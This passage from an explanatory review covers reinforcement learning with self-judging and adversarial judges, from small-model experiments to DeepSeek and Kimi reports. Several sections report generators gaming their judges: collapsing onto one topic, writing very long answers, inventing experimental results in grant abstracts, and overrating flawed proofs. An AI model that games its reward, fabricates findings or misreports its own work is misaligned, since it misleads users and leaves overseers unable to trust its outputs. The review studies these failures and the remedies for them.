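With a large enough judge, the method matched or beat training on known answers, but it also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training. In chemistry, simple fine-tuning on the references beat every other method. The adversarial judge may have done better than right-or-wrong rewards there because it can score a nearly correct answer above a wild guess even when every attempt in a group fails.

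On two of the three tasks, training with a judge the same size as the generator fell well short of training on known answers. A model that judges itself can't use a judge larger than itself, so a version of this method with shared weights would probably have the same limitation on tasks like these.

### Imitating scientific abstracts

Bou and colleagues then asked the generator for plausible research abstracts without naming a field. The real abstracts used for comparison were all biomedical. In one run, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 whose prompt stated this, and it compared each generated abstract with a real one. The generator's reward kept rising, but 125 of its 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic in ecotoxicology rather than biomedicine. With an adversarial judge that trained alongside the generator, almost all abstracts became biomedical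 and remained varied.

The frozen judge also differed in that it had never trained on the references and gave all-or-nothing rewards. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where they trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. In one run, they trained a judge to tell the small model's answers from GPT-5-Chat's and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the judge with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When they kept training the judge, the run stayed stable for thousands of steps.

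In the hardest test, Bou and colleagues' generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. Five language models chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. People with or studying for a biomedical doctorate chose wrongly 55% of the time, no better than guessing. But they had already chosen wrongly 44% of the time before the generator's training, and with a margin of error of 9 points, it is uncertain whether the training made the generator better at fooling people.

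A generated abstract can be hard to detect without being good. Real proposals report preliminary findings, so the judge rewards abstracts that do the same, but a generator given only a title has to invent them. One successful abstract describes promising results in mice from experiments that never took place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge, which would let the judge detect abstracts that depart from them.

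### When the judge becomes too strong

An adversarial judge that spots every generated answer scores them all close to zero, which gives the generator little guidance on which are better. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) warns that a judge that improves too quickly leaves the generator with vanishing or uninformative gradients.

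With GRPO, the second problem is more likely. Scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 produce the same advantages as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, because the algorithm divides by the spread of scores within the group. The updates remain large, but they may depend on tiny differences between answers that all score as obvious fakes.

Bou and colleagues prevent this with an update gate. Before each update, the system measures how accurately the judge classifies the current answers and keeps a running average. If the average is above 90% for multiplication, or 75% for the other tasks, the judge skips the update so that the generator can catch up. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, the judge trains anyway, to stay current with the generator's answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines an adversarial judge with known answers, uses a similar rule. Bou and colleagues report no run without the gate, so its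 contribution is unknown.

Ye, Dong and colleagues train their judge on every batch, so their experiments give some idea of what happens without a gate. Enlarging the judge from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter generator's score from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7-billion-parameter generator, a judge twice as large made almost no difference. Skipping the generator's initial fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers also lowered the score by about a point, which they attribute to the judge telling the answers apart too easily. But larger judges helped in Bou and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because of the gate, or perhaps because numbers and formulas give a judge fewer stylistic clues than chat does.

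For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also kept two copies of the judge. One is trained, and the other supplies the rewards and tracks the first by the same kind of averaging as in *Co-rewarding*. Each update moves the scoring copy's weights 0.5% of the way toward the trained copy's. At that rate, it needs about 140 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed target, so the reward never changes abruptly.

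A judge trained only on the generator's latest answers can also lose its ability to recognise old tricks, which the generator can then use again. In the grant experiment, a third of each judge batch therefore came from the generator's earlier answers or the references paired with them. Ma and colleagues tested this remedy on the system built by Ye, Dong and colleagues, replacing half of the judge's new comparisons with older ones. The judge's accuracy then fell below chance once instead of six times, and the trained models' scores rose by 1 to 2 points. Even with all these measures, the judge's accuracy on new answers repeatedly fell and recovered in the grant experiment.

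### An adversarial judge that shares the generator's weights

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) comes closest to testing shared weights with labels of this kind. One model both writes answers and compares them with expert answers. As judge, it receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for declaring a tie. As generator, it receives 1 when the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's. If the reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values tested, the judge should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. This gives it a sensible option once the generator's answers are nearly as good as the expert's.

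On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with shared weights and 39.4% with two separate models. The difference is about one standard error, so sharing weights saved memory but had no clear effect on accuracy. Removing the store of old answers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 35.4%. Training on known answers reached 50.9%, which is consistent with the weaker results Bou and colleagues obtained with judges no larger than the generator.

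Cai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poetry, where no answer key exists. GPT-5 preferred the model's poems to those by experts 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert poems. The rewards of the two roles and the quality of the poems oscillated during training, although the general trend was upward. They compared shared and separate weights only on mathematics, so it is not known whether separate weights would have made the poetry training steadier.

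## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek: what developers of large models have reported

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that release their models' weights, have described self-judging in far larger models, and both now train judging explicitly. Their reports mainly show what developers do, because they rarely include the comparison needed to tell whether the judge training helped.

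### DeepSeek-V3: feedback from the model's own votes

The earliest of these accounts is a short passage in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek treated the reward as a solved problem where outside tools could check an answer, as in some coding and mathematics tasks. For more general requests, it had DeepSeek-V3 evaluate answers and used a vote among the evaluations as feedback. This followed constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges according to written principles. DeepSeek added its own principles to steer the training.

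The passage mentions no reward, ranking or imitation of the votes themselves, so going by this description, the judging was emergent. The model may still have seen examples of judging earlier in its training, and such examples mattered a great deal in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

Voting evens out an untrained judge's random errors, but adding votes does not remove a bias that affects every verdict, such as a preference for long answers. DeepSeek reports a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gives no figures where it describes the method, and it does not separate the effect of voting from that of the written principles.

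### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checkable tasks

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Its reinforcement learning included both tasks that a program can check and tasks such as creative writing. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the model acts as its own critic on the latter.

Moonshot explicitly trained the critic in two stages. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of public and in-house preference data as initial training in judging. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the model's latest answers to checkable problems.

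Moonshot does not specify the form of these exercises or the loss. If the exercises resemble those in SPARK and V1, the critic trains on judging right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, then ranks responses with no known best answer, such as four versions of a short story.

SPARK and V1 mostly use the resulting skill on the kinds of task it was learned on, whereas Kimi K2 relies on that skill carrying over to tasks with no right answer. Moonshot argues that the checkable results anchor the critic's more subjective judgements. It also argues that regular updates keep the critic's standards in step with the generator, which answers the usual objection to a frozen judge.

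The first part is harder to assess. A critic trained on correct and incorrect solutions should get better at spotting false claims and gaps in an argument, which would help it judge a research report. It is less obvious why such training would help it choose the better of two stories. Yu and colleagues' judge, which was trained on pairs of answers in which the better one was known, improved much more on reasoning than on difficult chat.

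Written criteria do some of the work that the labels can't. The critic compares answers in pairs, using three kinds of rubric:

- **Core rubrics** cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** forbid particular tricks. An answer may not open by complimenting the user, and it may not contain a sentence explaining why it is a good answer.
- **Human-written rubrics** apply to particular kinds of instruction.

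The rule against explaining why an answer is good is presumably there because such sentences can sway the judge without improving the answer.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics, which penalise disclaimers and reward a single decisive answer, may lead the critic to favour confident answers to questions that call for doubt. More training on mathematics would not correct this, since a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would still favour them.

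Moonshot used the generator for only some of the judging. It also trained a separate judge to check answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the material given to the model did not support.

Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. On Arena-Hard 2.0, which is graded by a language model, its win rate was 54.5% on hard prompts and 85.0% on creative writing. In July 2025 it ranked fifth in a public comparison based on users' votes. These results reflect its whole training and do not isolate the critic's effect. Comparing Kimi K2 with a run that froze the critic after its initial fine-tuning would show what the later updates added.

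### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding honest self-assessment

A mathematical proof usually has no final answer for a program to check. To train their verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues therefore collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had an existing model write and refine solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If an expert gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *s′*, the verifier's reward for the score was

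$$
R_{\text{score}}(s', s) = 1 - |s' - s|
$$

with 0, 0.5 and 1 as the possible scores. A near miss earns partial credit, but, as with V1's reward without its cut-off, a verifier torn between 1 and 0 does best to give whichever score it thinks more likely.

The meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's criticisms, was at first a separate model. Shao and colleagues then also trained the verifier on experts' grades of analyses, so that one model could do both jobs.

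A generator that wrote proofs received the verifier's scores as its reward. It learned to improve a proof when given outside criticism. But when it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

This is the closest any of these reports comes to testing emergent judging, and the result is unfavourable. It is more surprising because the generator starts from the verifier's weights in the procedure that Shao and colleagues describe. However, they give no error rates, and the generator may not lack skill at judging. It may continue to defend a proof it has just argued for, whereas the verifier reads the proof afresh. Giving the generator its own proofs under the verifier's prompt would have distinguished between these explanations.

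Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding the self-assessment too. The generator's full reward is

$$
R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}
$$

Here *R_Y* and *s* both denote the verifier's score for the proof, and *s′* is the score the generator gives itself. *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the written self-assessment, and *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required layout. If *R*_format and *R*_meta are both 1, the possible rewards are as follows.

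| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that a proof is worthless, 0 for falsely claiming that it is correct, and up to 1.00 for repairing it. It therefore gains most by using its self-criticism to improve the proof before it finishes. To encourage this, the prompt includes the marking criteria and an instruction to keep fixing problems until the generator can make no further progress.

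All of these rewards depend on the verifier's judgement. If the verifier misses an error, the generator receives the full reward for writing the flawed proof and declaring it correct. Both roles then learn the same mistake, as they do when CoVerRL's majority answer is wrong.

### Keeping the verifier up to date

In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then trained the generator starting from the resulting checkpoint. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a checkpoint fine-tuned on filtered outputs from both roles. This schedule, which explicitly trained the verifier between periods of generator training, was much like the alternating schedule that worked best for Chen and colleagues.

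The verifier needed labels for the new proofs. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. At first the researchers helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They later automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model writes *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
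3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose there are eight analyses and *k* is 2. Two analyses give the proof 0, one gives it 0.5 and five give it 1. If the meta-verifications support both zeros, the label is 0. If they support only one, the proof gets no automatic label. If they reject the criticisms in all three analyses that scored the proof below 1, the label is 1.

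The method can teach the verifier something new because many analyses can find errors that a single one misses. If one analysis has a 10% chance of detecting an error, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once. Training on the resulting label can then help the verifier detect such errors on its first attempt. But if the verifier cannot detect the error, the flawed proof enters the training set with a perfect score.

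In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but do not say how often. They also give no values for *n*, *m* and *k*, so it is hard to estimate how many errors got through.

### What the proof scores measure

Some of the published results rely on scores from the same verifier used to train the generator. On 91 of DeepSeek's own test problems, this verifier scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. Unlike the other models, DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with this verifier, which gives it an advantage that may be unrelated to the quality of its proofs.

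The same applies to a test on 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each one up to seven times. Its scores rose with more revisions. The proofs it rated highest scored well above the average, so its self-assessments predicted the verifier's marks, as they had been trained to do.

The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians marked the proofs. To produce them, one model both wrote and checked proofs. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair, or 512 new proofs per round. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

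| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the remaining problems, it typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging because the judge shares its weights with the generator, yet did not simply approve its own mistakes. However, the model fell short of a full solution on only four problems across the three competitions, so it had few mistakes to catch.

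These results show that a system with an explicitly trained judge can write very good proofs, but the paper has no run that leaves the judge untrained. A run that rewarded the proof but not the self-assessment would have been especially useful, as would one that froze the first verifier for all later iterations.

### Changes in 2026

With its next general model, DeepSeek extended explicit judge training to open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. The generator itself judged answers against rubrics, replacing conventional reward models that output only a number. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the generator jointly to answer and to judge.

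This differs from the earlier account of DeepSeek-V3, which describes using the model's votes to train its answers but does not mention training the model to vote. DeepSeek says that the new judge scores answers very reliably and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. The annotations presumably supply the standard for rewarding judgements, though DeepSeek does not explain how.

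It also gives no accuracy figures for the judge and no comparison with an untrained one. DeepSeek calls the approach superior, apparently to conventional reward models. Even a full comparison with such a model would test three changes at once, because the new judge reasons in writing, shares the generator's weights and is trained during the loop.

It is also unclear how much of the trained judging skill reaches the released model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them into one model through distillation. In this stage, the final model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to it:

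$$
\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)
$$

where π_θ is the final model, π_{E_i} is specialist *i*, and *w_i* is that specialist's weight. The loss acts directly on judging only if the prompts include judging tasks, which the account of this stage does not mention. If they don't, the final model's judging would again be emergent, even though its teachers had trained as judges.

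*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended model-based judging to more kinds of work, with judges for chat, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished documents or designs. The judges grade qualities such as relevance, level of detail and visual appeal. Where a task has a checkable result, their grades supplement the reward for that result. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different settings so that the generator can't succeed by exploiting a single one.

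Moonshot describes what these judges grade, but not how it trained them or whether it continued to update them from checkable tasks, so they can't count as evidence for either side. Moonshot also used a judge with separate weights, the older Kimi K2, to check the new model's answers to one set of visual puzzles.

### Adoption as evidence

None of these developers reports a comparison run that differs only in whether the judge was trained, and Meituan does not report one for its alternating schedule either. Cost alone does not explain the omission, since developers do publish controlled comparisons of other parts of their training. Moonshot, for example, tested a method for shortening its models' reasoning and found that it reduced output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

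Several companies chose explicit judge training, which is still some evidence in its favour. They can run private tests, and they have a strong incentive to drop expensive steps that do not help. But they may have kept this one for practical reasons. If the judge shares the generator's weights, developers do not have to maintain a separate reward model, and a judge that uses rubrics can take on a new task without new preference labels. Both advantages would remain without explicit training of the judgements.

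Because DeepSeek trains specialists, it could run a proper test with less compute than training the full model twice. It could train one specialist, for example in writing, once with the reward for judgements and once without it, and have people compare the answers. Both runs could use the same rubrics, prompts and starting checkpoint.
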